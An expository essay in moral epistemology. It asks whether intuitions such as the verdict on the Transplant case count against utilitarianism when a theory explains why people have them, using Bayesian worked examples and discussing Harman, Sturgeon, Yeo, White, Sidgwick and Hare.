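# Whether Moral Intuitions Can Count as Evidence Against Theories That Explain Them

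## What is a moral intuition, and how is it used against a theory?

Moral philosophers often test a general theory of right and wrong by working out what it implies about particular cases. If an implication seems plainly wrong, they count that against the theory. Defenders of the theory commonly reply that people would find the implication wrong even if it were right, because upbringing, emotion or natural selection would have given them that reaction. Philosophers disagree about how much this reply weakens the objection.

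Critics of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, often cite a case called Transplant. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a surgeon with five dying patients who need organ transplants. A healthy young man's organs could save all five, but he refuses to donate them. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not take them without his consent. Yet five deaths are worse than one, so utilitarianism appears to permit the operation and even to require it.

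A utilitarian can point out that such a surgeon would probably get caught, and that frightened patients would then stay away from hospitals. Critics therefore stipulate that the killing stays secret. In the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga's version, from Oxford University Press's *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (2019), an army medic kills a soldier who came in with a toothache, and in the chaos of the war no one ever finds out. Crooked Timber's blog post *Counterintuitive intuitions* objects that intuition is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a case with so many counterintuitive assumptions. It adds that the five patients could draw lots and use the loser's healthy organs, which would save as many lives without violating anyone's rights. The critic would need another stipulation to rule that out.

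Even if the critic does so, the utilitarian can reply, as Climenhaga outlines, that killing patients for their organs would have terrible consequences in most similar cases, and that people confuse the medic's situation with those cases. *The Rights Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, similarly argues that murder is almost always wrong and that people may be bad at spotting the exceptions. Utilitarians also tend to favour strong dispositions against killing, and two-level utilitarianism makes this part of the theory. So the utilitarian can accept that the operation seems wrong, but add that it would seem wrong even if utilitarianism were true.

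### Intuitions, sentiments and considered judgements

The reaction that people reported to Thomson is a moral intuition. In *Moral Intuition*, McMahan (2013) defines this as a moral judgement that a person does not infer from her other beliefs. Someone who considers torturing a cat, for example, judges immediately that it would be wrong, without consulting any premises. An intuition need not come quickly, since a person may have to study a complicated case for a long time before she reaches a judgement. An intuition can also be about a general principle. The claim that killing people is generally wrong is an intuition for someone who finds it compelling straight away, but not for someone who generalised it from many examples or deduced it from what God forbids.

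McMahan treats intuitions as a kind of belief. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, prefers to treat an intuition as a separate state, in which something seems true when one thinks about it and before one reasons about it. The argument for separating the two is that people can have an intuition without the corresponding belief. For example, early set theory included the axiom that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The axiom leads to contradictions, but it still seems right to people who know about them.

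The choice between these accounts makes some difference in Transplant. If intuitions are beliefs, a convinced utilitarian who thinks it permissible for the surgeon to operate might have no contrary intuition left to explain. If they are seemings, the operation can keep seeming wrong to her, and she has to explain why. We can cover both accounts by saying that a person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to her, or she finds it compelling, without having inferred it from other claims.

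That definition doesn't require the claim to be true. Some philosophers, including Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau, have understood intuitions as a grasp of self-evident propositions, which anyone is justified in believing just by understanding them. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, endorses the objection that this view makes truth a condition of having an intuition. The objection matters here because, on this view, a utilitarian and her critic would have to settle who was right about Transplant before they could agree that people have an intuition about it.

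Moral sentiments are emotional responses, such as indignation or guilt, that present something as good or bad. They usually accompany intuitions, and psychologists do not always separate the two. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose definition Musschenga quotes, counts a feeling of good or bad, liking or disliking, as part of the intuition itself. Huemer holds that an intuition is a cognitive state with a proposition as its content, whereas an emotion is not cognitive. Everyday cases support some separation. A woman from a strict Sabbath-keeping family may feel guilty about working on the day of rest long after it has stopped seeming wrong to her, and a tired magistrate can see that a sentence is unjust without feeling indignant. Explaining why people feel horror at the surgeon's knife therefore does not yet explain why the operation seems wrong to them.

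The term "considered judgement" comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his conditions. The person must be able to judge well (reasonably informed, for instance), must be in a state to do so (not frightened or upset), and must want to get the answer right, with nothing to gain or lose by it. Rawls also discards judgements that people make hesitantly. Unlike an intuition, a considered judgement may rest on inference. Plenty of intuitions also fail Rawls's conditions. White people in the American South before the Civil War had an enormous stake in believing that slavery was justified, and McMahan recalls that the vast majority of them thought it obvious.

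### Testing a theory by cases

The method of counterexamples uses arguments of this form: if utilitarianism is true, the surgeon may operate; the surgeon may not operate; therefore, utilitarianism is false. The argument is valid, and the first premise follows from the theory and the details of the case, so whether it succeeds depends on the second premise. The intuition is meant to support that premise.

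Thomson also uses the method against a non-utilitarian principle. The philosopher Philippa Foot had suggested that the surgeon must refrain because killing is so much worse than letting die that killing one person is worse than letting five die. Thomson answers with a case she calls Bystander at the Switch, or Switch for short. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. A passer-by can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If he throws the switch, he kills one person, and if he does nothing, he lets five die, so on Foot's principle he may not throw it. It seems to Thomson that he may, so she rejects the principle.

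In another of her cases, which later writers call Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge above the track. The only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off the bridge into its path. As in Switch, one person would die and five would live. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong. Her evidence for these verdicts is informal: she put cases to people she met, and for Switch she relies mainly on her own reaction. She also reports that some people think turning the trolley is permissible but feel uneasy about it.

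When a theory conflicts with an intuition, a philosopher can give up the principle, as Thomson did, or give up the intuition, and the conflict alone does not settle which. The usual procedure, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium, is to adjust principles and judgements to each other until they fit. In its narrow form, one looks for principles that match one's starting judgements and makes only minor corrections to those judgements. In its wide form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from outside ethics, including psychology and evolutionary theory. Any starting judgement may then change.

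The utilitarian's reply about Transplant needs wide reflective equilibrium. In narrow equilibrium, the judgement that the surgeon may not operate is one of the judgements a principle has to fit, and where it came from is irrelevant. Wide equilibrium also includes background theories, so a psychological explanation of the judgement can be a reason to revise it.

### Do philosophers use intuitions as evidence?

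Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject this description and deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. On their view, someone who argues from Transplant reasons from the fact that the operation is wrong, rather than from the fact that it seems wrong to her. Her evidence is therefore a fact about the surgeon, not about her own mind.

Ichikawa (2012), in *Intuition in Contemporary Philosophy*, who shares some of these doubts, observes that several of the most famous thought experiments first appeared without the word "intuition", including one about abortion that Thomson published in 1971. Following Cappelen, he suggests that philosophers who write "intuitively" may only be softening a claim, as people do with "I think". Ichikawa could naturally answer an argument that nobody owns anything by saying that intuitively he owns a tweed jacket, but it would be strange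 to conclude that his evidence for owning it is an intuition. He concedes, however, that the vocabulary shows little about whether philosophers rely on intuitions. Chemists rely on their eyesight, and nobody expects their journal articles to mention it. Thomson does write, in the 1985 article, of acts that "intuition tells us" are permissible.

Climenhaga (2018), in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy*, argues instead from how philosophers work. They tend to believe what they find intuitive, and they reject a theory more confidently when they have several counterexamples from different sorts of case. They also offer error theories, meaning accounts of why a false claim seems true, for the intuitions that conflict with their own views. Andow (2021), in *If Philosophers Aren't Using Intuitions as Evidence, What Are They Doing?*, replies on behalf of the sceptics that the constant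 appeal to cases could serve a purely explanatory purpose. That may be true of many cases discussed in seminars, but it is harder to believe where philosophers offer error theories, because they would not need to explain away an intuition about a case that was only an illustration.

Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, denies that ethicists offer the intuitiveness of a claim as evidence for that claim. But he accepts that they argue from claims that happen to be intuitive, and that they sometimes use the fact that people have an intuition as evidence for something else, such as a psychological theory.

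The utilitarian's reply matters even if Herok is right and the critic's evidence is simply the fact that the surgeon may not operate. The critic still needs to be entitled to assert this, and learning that she would have been just as sure of it if it were false would threaten that entitlement.

### Two senses of "explain"

Thomson and the utilitarian both claim to explain the intuition about Transplant, but they explain different things. Thomson tries to explain the intuition's content, which means showing why the claim that seems true is true. The utilitarian tries to explain its occurrence, which means showing what causes people to have the intuition, whether or not the claim is true.

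Thomson explains the content of the verdicts. The bystander at the switch redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge does infringe his rights, whether or not a trolley then hits him. The surgeon does not redirect an existing threat. His patients are in danger from organ failure, and he attacks someone who is not. If Thomson is right, these facts make the verdicts true. She admits that it is not clear to her why morality should make an exception for redirecting threats, so her explanation is unfinished, but it is the right kind of explanation.

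There can be a ready explanation for why people have an intuition but none for why it would be true. Huemer lists evaluations that most people would probably find plausible, such as that parents owe far more to their own children than to strangers, or that incest is wrong even between consenting partners. He says it is difficult to explain why these should be true, but easy to see why natural selection would have favored people who believed them.

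*The Rights Objection* offers the utilitarian one strategy of each kind. The first is to say that a real surgeon would have no good basis for ignoring the usual risk of disaster, so operating would be unacceptably risky by utilitarian standards. This explains the intuition's content, because it shows why operating would be wrong in any actual hospital. But the critic has stipulated that the case involves no such risks. Utilitarianism then implies that the surgeon may operate, so the utilitarian cannot show why it is true that he may not. She can use only the second strategy, which is to explain why the intuition occurs. She hopes to explain it away, which means explaining its occurrence so that it no longer counts against her theory.

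The critic also has a causal explanation of the intuition. Climenhaga says that if confusion with similar cases did not account for his intuition, the best explanation would be that he has a moral sense that has picked up the actual wrongness of the act. So the dispute over Transplant is largely about what causes the intuition. Both sides expect people to recoil from the operation, and whether a reaction they both expect can favour either side is a question about probability.

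### Undercutting and rebutting

Philosophers distinguish two ways evidence can lose its force. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that what the evidence indicates is false. For example, a friend tells you the library is open today, but you find the doors locked and a notice that reads "closed". An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, but not a reason to think that what it indicates is false. For example, a thermometer shows that a child has a fever, but you then learn that it had been lying on a hot radiator. The child may still have a fever, but the reading no longer gives you much reason to think so. Undercutting comes in degrees. If the thermometer had only been near the radiator, the reading would keep some of its value.

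McMahan doubts that a utilitarian can at present rebut the intuition about Transplant by arguing that her theory is true. People accept that modern physics has overturned many beliefs that seemed obvious, because physical theories predict and explain so much and give so much control over nature. No moral theory has comparable support, and philosophers do not agree about what would justify one. It is therefore easier to defend a strong intuition against a moral theory than to defend a common-sense belief about matter against physics.

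This helps to explain why utilitarians turn to undercutting. They can argue that the reaction to Transplant comes from an unreliable source without first proving their theory. As in the thermometer example, though, a successful undercutter removes an objection to utilitarianism but gives no reason to believe that the surgeon may operate.

### Three kinds of theory

Utilitarianism, a moral theory, implies verdicts about what people may do, and an intuition can directly contradict one of those verdicts. But people also use intuitions against theories that imply no such verdicts.

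Some of these theories are about where morality comes from. Suppose someone holds that natural selection gave humans their moral attitudes because those attitudes helped their ancestors leave offspring, and that there is nothing more to morality than that. This implies nothing about whether a particular act of cruelty is permissible. An opponent may still object that cruelty seems wrong in itself, whatever anyone's ancestors gained or lost by it. The defender can answer that selection would have made cruelty seem wrong in itself whether or not it is.

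Other theories are about who made us. Someone who believes that a good and all-powerful god created human beings has to account for suffering that, it seems, no good being would permit. She may answer that the god had reasons to give people a moral sense that makes them object to suffering, so we should expect them to object even if the god is good. In this case, the god being judged also made the moral sense people use to judge it.

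## Can an intuition count against a theory that predicts it?

The utilitarian and her critic both expect people to recoil from the operation in Transplant. To work out which of them the reaction favours, let T be the theory under attack and let I be the fact that people have the intuition that T is false. In Transplant, I is the fact that the operation seems wrong to people although the theory permits it. P(T) is how confident a reasonable person would be in T, from 0 to 1, before she takes I into account, and P(T|I) is how confident she should be afterwards. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising confidence in the light of evidence, connects the two:

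P(T|I) = P(I|T) × P(T) / P(I)

P(I|T) is the probability that people would have the intuition if T were true. P(I) is the probability that they would have it, averaged over the cases where T is true and where T is false.

If T entails I, people are certain to have the intuition if T is true. P(I|T) is then 1, which leaves:

P(T|I) = P(T) / P(I)

Suppose a theory T entails I, the fact that people have a certain intuition. Then P(T | I) = P(T)/P(I). Since P(I) is at most 1, learning I cannot lower the probability of T, and it raises that probability if there was some chance that people would lack the intuition. The same holds outside ethics. If you suspect that a conjuror has hidden his assistant behind a mirror that makes the cabinet look empty, its empty appearance is no evidence against your suspicion.

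Whether the fact that people have an intuition (I) counts against a theory (T) depends on the likelihood ratio, P(I|T) divided by P(I|not-T). If people are just as likely to have the intuition when T is true as when it is false, the ratio is 1 and I doesn't change the probability of T, even if T doesn't entail I. If they are less likely to have it when T is true, I counts against T. This can happen even if T makes the intuition probable, because T's rivals may make it more probable still.

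### A worked example

Hardly any moral theory entails I. Utilitarianism implies that the surgeon may operate, but it implies nothing about what people will think of him, and it could be true in a world where everyone admired the operation. A theory on which natural selection or a creator gave people their moral attitudes may come closer, since it already includes claims about where those attitudes came from. To explain I, the utilitarian needs a separate psychological claim, E. E can be the claim that people confuse the case with the many similar ones in which killing a patient would be disastrous. Her critic could also accept E, because it doesn't imply anything about whether the operation is wrong.

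Suppose that a reasonable person starts with these probabilities:

- P(T) = 0.5. She is undecided about utilitarianism.
- P(I|not-T) = 0.9, with or without E. If utilitarianism is false, people will probably sense that the operation is wrong.
- P(E) = 0.2, whether or not T is true. She thinks the explanation possible but unlikely.
- P(I|T and E) = 0.9. If utilitarianism and the explanation are both true, people will probably have the intuition anyway.
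- P(I|T and not-E) = 0.15. If utilitarianism is true and the explanation is false, they probably won't.

She can now work out how likely the intuition would be if utilitarianism were true:

P(I|T) = (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 0.30

Since T and not-T start out equally probable, P(I) is halfway between 0.30 and 0.90, which is 0.60. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(T|I) = (0.30 × 0.5) / 0.60 = 0.25

So the intuition halves her confidence in utilitarianism. Now suppose that psychologists prove E experimentally, without assuming anything about whether utilitarianism is true. The intuition then has a probability of 0.9 whether or not utilitarianism is true, so her confidence returns to 0.5. It goes no higher, because E only undercuts the intuition.

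Merely proposing E leaves her confidence in utilitarianism at 0.25, because the calculation already gave E a 20% chance of being true. Proposing E can help if she had never thought of it and so had treated P(E) as zero. P(I|T) would then have been 0.15, and her confidence about 0.14. Hearing of E and giving it a 20% chance would raise her confidence to 0.25. To raise it further, the utilitarian needs evidence for E.

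She might try to avoid this by treating T and E as a single theory that predicts the intuition. The intuition supports this combined theory, raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.15. But that probability starts low because the combined theory is true only if both T and E are. The probability of utilitarianism without E falls from 0.40 to 0.10, so the total probability of utilitarianism is still 0.25.

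The evidence for E also has to be independent of the theory. Someone who assumes utilitarianism is true, and knows that people have the intuition, should think E 60% likely, since E would account for most of the cases in which people reject a true theory. Someone undecided about utilitarianism should think E only 30% likely. The utilitarian can't use the higher figure to defend her theory, because she gets it by assuming the theory is true.

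Many explanations are only partial. If psychologists establish one that gives people a 0.7 probability of having the intuition given utilitarianism, her confidence in utilitarianism would be about 0.44. The intuition would still count against the theory, though much less than before. Good but inconclusive evidence for E can have the same effect. If such evidence had made E about 73% likely at the start, P(I|T) would again be 0.7.

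| What the person knows or assumes | Probability of the intuition if T is true | Probability of T given the intuition |
|---|---|---|
| She has never considered E | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| She has heard of E and thinks it 20% likely | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| She knows that a partial explanation is true | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| She knows that E is true | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| T itself entails the intuition | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The critic also has to defend the figure of 0.9. "Not-T" covers every alternative to utilitarianism, including egoism, which permits the surgeon to do whatever benefits him most. And even if the operation is wrong, people will reliably find it wrong only if something connects their reactions to the moral facts. A moral sense, which Climenhaga suggests, would provide that connection, but the critic has to make it plausible that people have one.

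### Yeo's account of debunking

Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, uses the same mathematics to analyse arguments that an intuition loses support because its source does not track the truth. He first gives the intuitive claim, such as that the surgeon may not operate, a probability of 0.5. If people would have the intuition with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, having the intuition raises the claim's probability to 0.9.

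The debunker then offers an explanation of where the intuition came from. Yeo argues that this explanation, on its own, should not change anyone's confidence in the claim. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a test is unreliable before seeing a result from it learns nothing about her patient. The explanation matters because it changes how strongly the intuition supports the claim, so it works as an undercutting defeater.

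Some stories make true positives less likely. If people could easily have evolved differently, or if different wording would have changed their answers, they might well have lacked the intuition even though the claim was true. Lowering the probability of a true positive from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces confidence in the claim from 0.9 to 0.83. Other stories make false positives more likely, because people would have had the intuition even if the claim were false. Raising the probability of a false positive from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces confidence from 0.9 to 0.64. If both stories are true, the two probabilities are equal and confidence in the claim returns to 0.5.

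Yeo proves that if an intuition was some evidence for a claim to begin with, an increase in false positives always weakens that evidence more than an equal decrease in true positives. The worked example follows the same pattern. If the utilitarian shows that P(I|T) is 0.7 instead of 0.3, the probability of her theory rises back to 0.44. If she shows instead that P(I|not-T) is 0.5 and not 0.9, perhaps because people brought up elsewhere react differently, it rises back to only about 0.38. She therefore does better to argue that the operation would seem wrong even if it were permissible than to argue that it might easily not have seemed wrong.

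Debunkers often conclude that people should suspend judgement about the claim. Yeo replies that a debunking story shows only that they should become somewhat less confident, and that some people need not change their minds at all. Someone who already thought the operation would seem wrong whether or not it was has given the intuition no weight, so she has no reason to become less confident. Someone who thought her intuitions had almost no chance of being right when the claim is true might even have to trust them more after hearing the debunker's estimate.

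Critics of an intuition also risk counting the same flaw twice. Yeo accepts the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill's argument that if we already know how reliable an immediate psychological process is, we learn nothing more about its reliability from its distant origins. A utilitarian who has shown that people confuse Transplant with ordinary murders can't discount their intuition again on the grounds that evolution made them prone to that confusion.

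These probabilities are much harder to estimate in ethics than in medicine. A doctor can try a test on patients she already knows have the disease, but nobody can compare people's reactions in a world where utilitarianism is known to be true with their reactions in one where it is known to be false. Any estimate of P(I|T) therefore depends on a view about what causes moral intuitions, and in particular on whether moral facts are among the causes.

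### Harman and Sturgeon on moral explanations

In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality*, Gilbert Harman (1977) argues that moral facts do not seem to explain anyone's moral reactions. He compares two observers. The first, a physicist, sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately judges that a proton has gone by. Her judgement supports her theory because the best explanation of the judgement includes a proton that caused the trail. If her training and expectations alone explained the judgement equally well, it would be no evidence of a proton.

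The other observer considers Harman's version of Transplant, in which the healthy patient is in Room 306, and immediately judges that the doctor must not cut him up. Harman says we need only mention her moral sensibility to explain this judgement, and she may have acquired that from her upbringing. Whether the operation really is wrong seems irrelevant. The same goes for someone who sees children set fire to a cat and judges that they are acting wrongly. To explain her judgement, we need to assume that there are children, petrol and a cat, but we don't seem to need to assume that what the children are doing is wrong.

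If Harman is right, people would presumably be equally likely to have an intuition whether it was true or false. P(I|T) would then equal P(I|not-T) for every theory, and the utilitarian would not need a special explanation of Transplant. But she also could not use intuitions to support her own theory. For example, Harman describes a doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others. It seems right to save the five, but this intuition would not be evidence for utilitarianism.

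The inference needs another step, though. We can explain a thermometer's reading by the height of the mercury, without mentioning the child's temperature, and the reading is still evidence of a fever because a fever pushes the mercury up. In the same way, moral sensibility could explain the judgement about Room 306 and still respond to moral facts. Harman's argument therefore also relies on his claim that there does not seem to be any way for the rightness or wrongness of a situation to affect a person's perceptual apparatus. Someone who believes in a moral sense has to explain how rightness or wrongness could have that effect.

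Numbers don't cause anyone's perceptions, but Harman thinks observation supports mathematics indirectly, because physicists need it to explain what they observe. A lecture handout from Harvard University (2022) points out that observation could support moral facts in a similar way, if they helped explain something other than moral judgements. So Harman's crucial claim has to be that we don't need moral facts to explain any non-moral fact.

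The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon denies this broader claim. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his reply, which begins with a test. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon supposes that there are moral facts and asks what would have happened if some of them had been different. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would never have ordered the murder of Europe's Jews. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly. If the children's treatment of the cat had been acceptable, we would not have condemned it.

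These claims rely on the widely accepted idea that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. To imagine that the children were doing nothing wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as stroking the cat. Whether an observer would then have judged them differently is an empirical question. If she hates children and always assumes they are misbehaving, she would have condemned them anyway, so the wrongness does not explain her judgement.

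Sturgeon considers the objection that this is the wrong comparison, because Harman may want us to keep the children's act exactly as it was and suppose only that it was not wrong. Sturgeon grants that we might then still have judged it wrong, because we would be relying on badly mistaken moral assumptions. He replies that a physicist whose background theories were badly mistaken would also "see" a proton when something else had caused the trail. He concludes that neither reading creates a special problem for ethics, since moral facts pass the test on the first reading and physical facts fail it along with moral facts on the second.

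Harman can reply that the proton is supposed to explain the trail, so it is unfair to the physicist to imagine the trail without the proton. The wrongness of burning a cat, however, does not seem to explain why the children burn it, so we can fairly imagine the act without the wrongness.

Some philosophers answer that the explanation already included the wrongness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) illustrates this view with Midshipman Woodworth, who was vain, indecisive and indifferent to people he was supposed to help. Harman would explain his conduct by these traits, without adding that he was a bad person. For Sturgeon, these traits make him a bad person, so an explanation that includes them already includes his badness. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point with a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson was enough to make the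 pigeon peck, but its being red may still have been relevant.

Even if Sturgeon is right, his argument does not settle Transplant. The utilitarian and her critic can agree that people are reacting to the killing of an unwilling man. The critic thinks this feature makes the operation wrong, so the wrongness helps to explain the reaction. The utilitarian thinks it does not make an act wrong when killing saves more lives, so wrongness is no part of her explanation. We would have to know which theory was true before we could say whether a moral fact explains the intuition.

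### Does evidence have to be explained by what it supports?

Harman's argument suggests that an intuition is evidence for a claim only if the claim's truth helps to explain why people have the intuition. In his second chapter, Harman says the simplest version of this requirement is too strong. It would allow us to have evidence for hypotheses of a given sort only if such hypotheses sometimes help to explain our observations. Facts about the average American never explain what anyone observes about a particular American, but we can still have evidence for them because we can define them in terms of facts about individuals.

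Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts about people's interests or social roles, and those facts do explain things. Harman thinks this is plausible for a good watch, whose goodness may consist in things like keeping accurate time. A reduction is harder to give for Room 306, where the interests of the five patients conflict with those of the one, and nobody has a precise one to offer. *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) attributes to Harman the conclusion that there are no moral facts, but in the chapter he says more cautiously that ethics "remains problematic" and that the nihilist, who denies moral facts, might be right.

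The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a more direct objection to the requirement. If Smith stays out in the sun all day, that is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, but the evidence explains the sunburn rather than the other way around. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. So a more plausible requirement would be some explanatory connection between the intuition and the moral fact, in whichever direction it runs.

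Some replies to debunking arguments rely on a common cause of this kind. Yeo reports the suggestion that if well-being is good, and what helps people reproduce also tends to promote their well-being, then a moral belief that evolution favoured is somewhat more likely to be true. On this view, learning the debunker's explanation can raise the probability of the claim instead of leaving it unchanged. Yeo notes that even defenders of such replies often admit that the correlation may be weak. A weak correlation would preserve some of an intuition's force but would not justify much confidence in it.

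The philosopher Joel Pust has argued that explanatory requirements of this sort undermine themselves. The requirement is a claim about what counts as a good reason for belief, and philosophers find it attractive because it fits their intuitions about particular cases. One such intuition is that the physicist would have no evidence of a proton if her expectations alone explained her judgement. But a psychologist could explain why philosophers have these intuitions without assuming that the intuitions are true. By the requirement's own standard, then, nobody has evidence for it. Its defenders could restrict it to moral intuitions, but they would have to explain why intuitions about good reasons for belief should be exempt.

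The utilitarian does not need the general requirement. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) distinguish the argument that we can explain moral beliefs without assuming they are true from the argument that a particular process forms beliefs badly. They call it controversial whether learning that moral beliefs can be explained this way makes anyone's belief unjustified. A utilitarian who shows that people misjudge Transplant because they confuse it with other cases is giving the second kind of argument, and she can accept that many other intuitions are good evidence.

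### Intuitions that justify directly

The calculations so far treat the intuition as a fact about people and estimate how likely that fact is under each theory. Huemer would object to starting there, because he holds that all justification for moral beliefs comes ultimately from intuition. On his view, when something seems true to a person, that alone gives her some justification for believing it, as long as she has no reason to doubt it. A critic who finds the operation wrong can therefore start from the premise that it is wrong, without first showing that her moral intuitions are reliable or estimating how likely she would be to have this one if utilitarianism were true.

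Most people seem to treat perception this way. If you look down and seem to see your hands, you don't first check whether somebody has replaced them with plastic copies. White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that you still need independent justification for rejecting such possibilities. He is arguing against "dogmatism", a view associated with the philosopher James Pryor, which says you only need to have no reason to take them seriously. One of his objections uses the same result from probability theory as the argument at the start of this section. The hypothesis that you have plastic copies that look just like hands entails that you will seem to see hands, so seeming to see them cannot make the hypothesis less probable.

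The same thing happens in Transplant. Let D be the possibility that utilitarianism is true and people have the contrary intuition anyway. D entails that they have the intuition, so observing it cannot lower the probability of D, which rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The probability that utilitarianism is false, as the critic claims, also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75. Both can rise because the intuition rules out the possibility that utilitarianism is true and people find the operation acceptable. But if utilitarianism is false, D is false, so the critic can never be more confident that utilitarianism is false than that D is. Before she considered the intuition, she was 85% confident that D was false. To reach 75% confidence that utilitarianism is false, she must already have been at least 75% confident that the intuition would not mislead her, and the intuition did not give her that confidence.

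One defence of views like Huemer's, *In defence of dogmatism*, replies that White's argument treats having an experience and believing that one has it as equally strong evidence, which a dogmatist need not accept. In Transplant, the derivation uses the fact that people have the intuition, but a critic could say that her justification comes from the operation's seeming wrong to her. The distinction is real, but it helps her less once she knows a lot about her own psychology. If she learns that the operation would seem wrong to her whichever theory was true, she has a reason for doubt, and on a view like Huemer's that reason can defeat the justification the seeming provides.

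Another reply is to question the mathematics. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, discuss whether the objection depends on classical logic, in which every claim is either true or false. Smith (2017), in *Intuitionistic probability and the bayesian objection to dogmatism*, says they observe that a result White's objection relies on fails in probability theory based on intuitionistic logic, which drops that assumption. (The name has nothing to do with moral intuitions.) A critic of utilitarianism who used this reply would have to drop the assumption too, which is a serious drawback, since most people who argue about Transplant assume that the surgeon either may operate or may not.

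In practice the two sides differ most when nobody knows whether E is true. For Huemer, the intuition keeps its force until someone provides a reason to doubt it, so the utilitarian has to find evidence for E. On White's view, the critic also needs a reason to think she would not have the intuition if utilitarianism were true. Once psychologists prove E, both can agree that the intuition has lost its force.

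### If moral truths are necessary

A more basic worry applies to all of these calculations. Many philosophers think that the most general moral principles could not have been otherwise. On this view, utilitarianism is either true in every possible situation or false in every possible situation. Someone who measures probability by the share of possible situations in which a claim is true must then give utilitarianism a probability of either 1 or 0. If it is 0, P(I|T) is undefined, because the usual definition divides by P(T). If it is 1, P(I|not-T) is undefined, because P(not-T) is 0. A critic who thinks utilitarianism is necessarily false can also object that the utilitarian is describing an impossible situation when she says that the operation would seem wrong even if her theory were true.

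Yeo answers that the probabilities should represent how confident a person ought to be, given what she knows. People can reasonably be unsure about necessary truths. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, but an eighteenth-century chemist could reasonably have been unsure whether water was an element. He could have asked how likely an experimental result would be if water were an element, and how likely if water were a compound, even though one of these was impossible.

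This answer works best if moral principles are like the claim about water, which nobody can settle by logic alone. It is less straightforward if they are like mathematical truths, because the standard rules of probability require complete confidence in every truth of logic, and even careful people lack that. Still, we can often estimate how reliable a source is without imagining different mathematics. If a student's calculator labels 391 (17 × 23) as prime, she can check how often it gives that answer for numbers that are not prime. Similarly, a utilitarian could look for cases where she and her critic agree about what is right, and check how often people reach the wrong verdict because they confuse one case with similar ones.

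Lillehammer (2011), in *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions*, considers the idea that facts about the causes of moral intuitions could never undermine them. He thinks this might be plausible if every moral intuition were an infallible grasp of a necessary truth, available to anyone who understood the concepts involved, but he doubts that all of them are. The verdict about Transplant is a poor candidate for such a grasp, since utilitarians understand the case as well as their critics do and many still believe the surgeon may operate.

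## When has a theory explained an intuition away?

A utilitarian who says that the surgeon's operation would seem wrong even if it were permissible needs evidence about why it seems wrong. Two earlier utilitarians, Henry Sidgwick and R. M. Hare, gave the fullest account of why it would. Sidgwick argued that ordinary moral rules already tend to promote happiness, although most people follow them for other reasons. Hare explained why people who have absorbed useful rules would recoil from breaking them even when breaking them would do more good.

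### Sidgwick on common-sense morality

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick compares the rules most people accept with the rules that would make people happiest. Starting from David Hume's work on the virtues, he argues that every character trait people commonly call a virtue is useful or pleasant to the person who has it or to others. To that extent, Sidgwick says, common-sense morality is "at least unconsciously Utilitarian".

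A rough match might be a coincidence, so Sidgwick looks for agreement in the details. The exceptions people allow to their moral rules mostly do good. When two duties conflict, or when people can't agree on how to interpret a rule, they argue about consequences, even if they think the rule is self-evident. They expect more courage from a soldier than from a priest, and less candour from a diplomat than from other people. Moral codes also vary with circumstances. Sidgwick borrows examples from the philosopher Dugald Stewart, who said South Sea Islanders treated theft as a minor offence because they needed little labour to live. Stewart also said people condemn lending at interest where there is little commerce, because the lender there usually profits from someone else's desperation. Sidgwick thinks these agreements together make a stronger argument than any one of them alone.

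Sidgwick says that moral attitudes that do not fit utilitarianism are often exaggerations of a useful sentiment, mistaken extensions of it, or remnants of one that used to be useful. A utilitarian could describe the reaction to Transplant as a mistaken extension of a useful horror of murder.

Sidgwick does not claim that people worked out their moral rules by calculating consequences. If they had, we would expect earlier writers to be more aware of the calculation, but he finds that they were, if anything, less aware of it. Aristotle, for example, limited courage to the dangers of war. We can explain this by how much a Greek's happiness depended on his city's survival, but Aristotle did not explain it that way. So a critic doesn't refute Sidgwick by saying that she wasn't thinking about consequences when she condemned the surgeon.

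The correlation does not show what causes people's intuitions. Adam Smith agreed with Hume that people approve of useful traits, but denied that they approve mainly because the traits are useful. A critic who believes that happiness and rights both matter would also expect most moral rules to promote happiness. To explain away the intuition about Transplant, a utilitarian must also explain how people come to have it.

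### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) distinguishes intuitive thinking, which applies simple rules such as "keep your promises", from critical thinking, which selects those rules and decides between them when they conflict. He developed this account further in *Moral Thinking* (1981).

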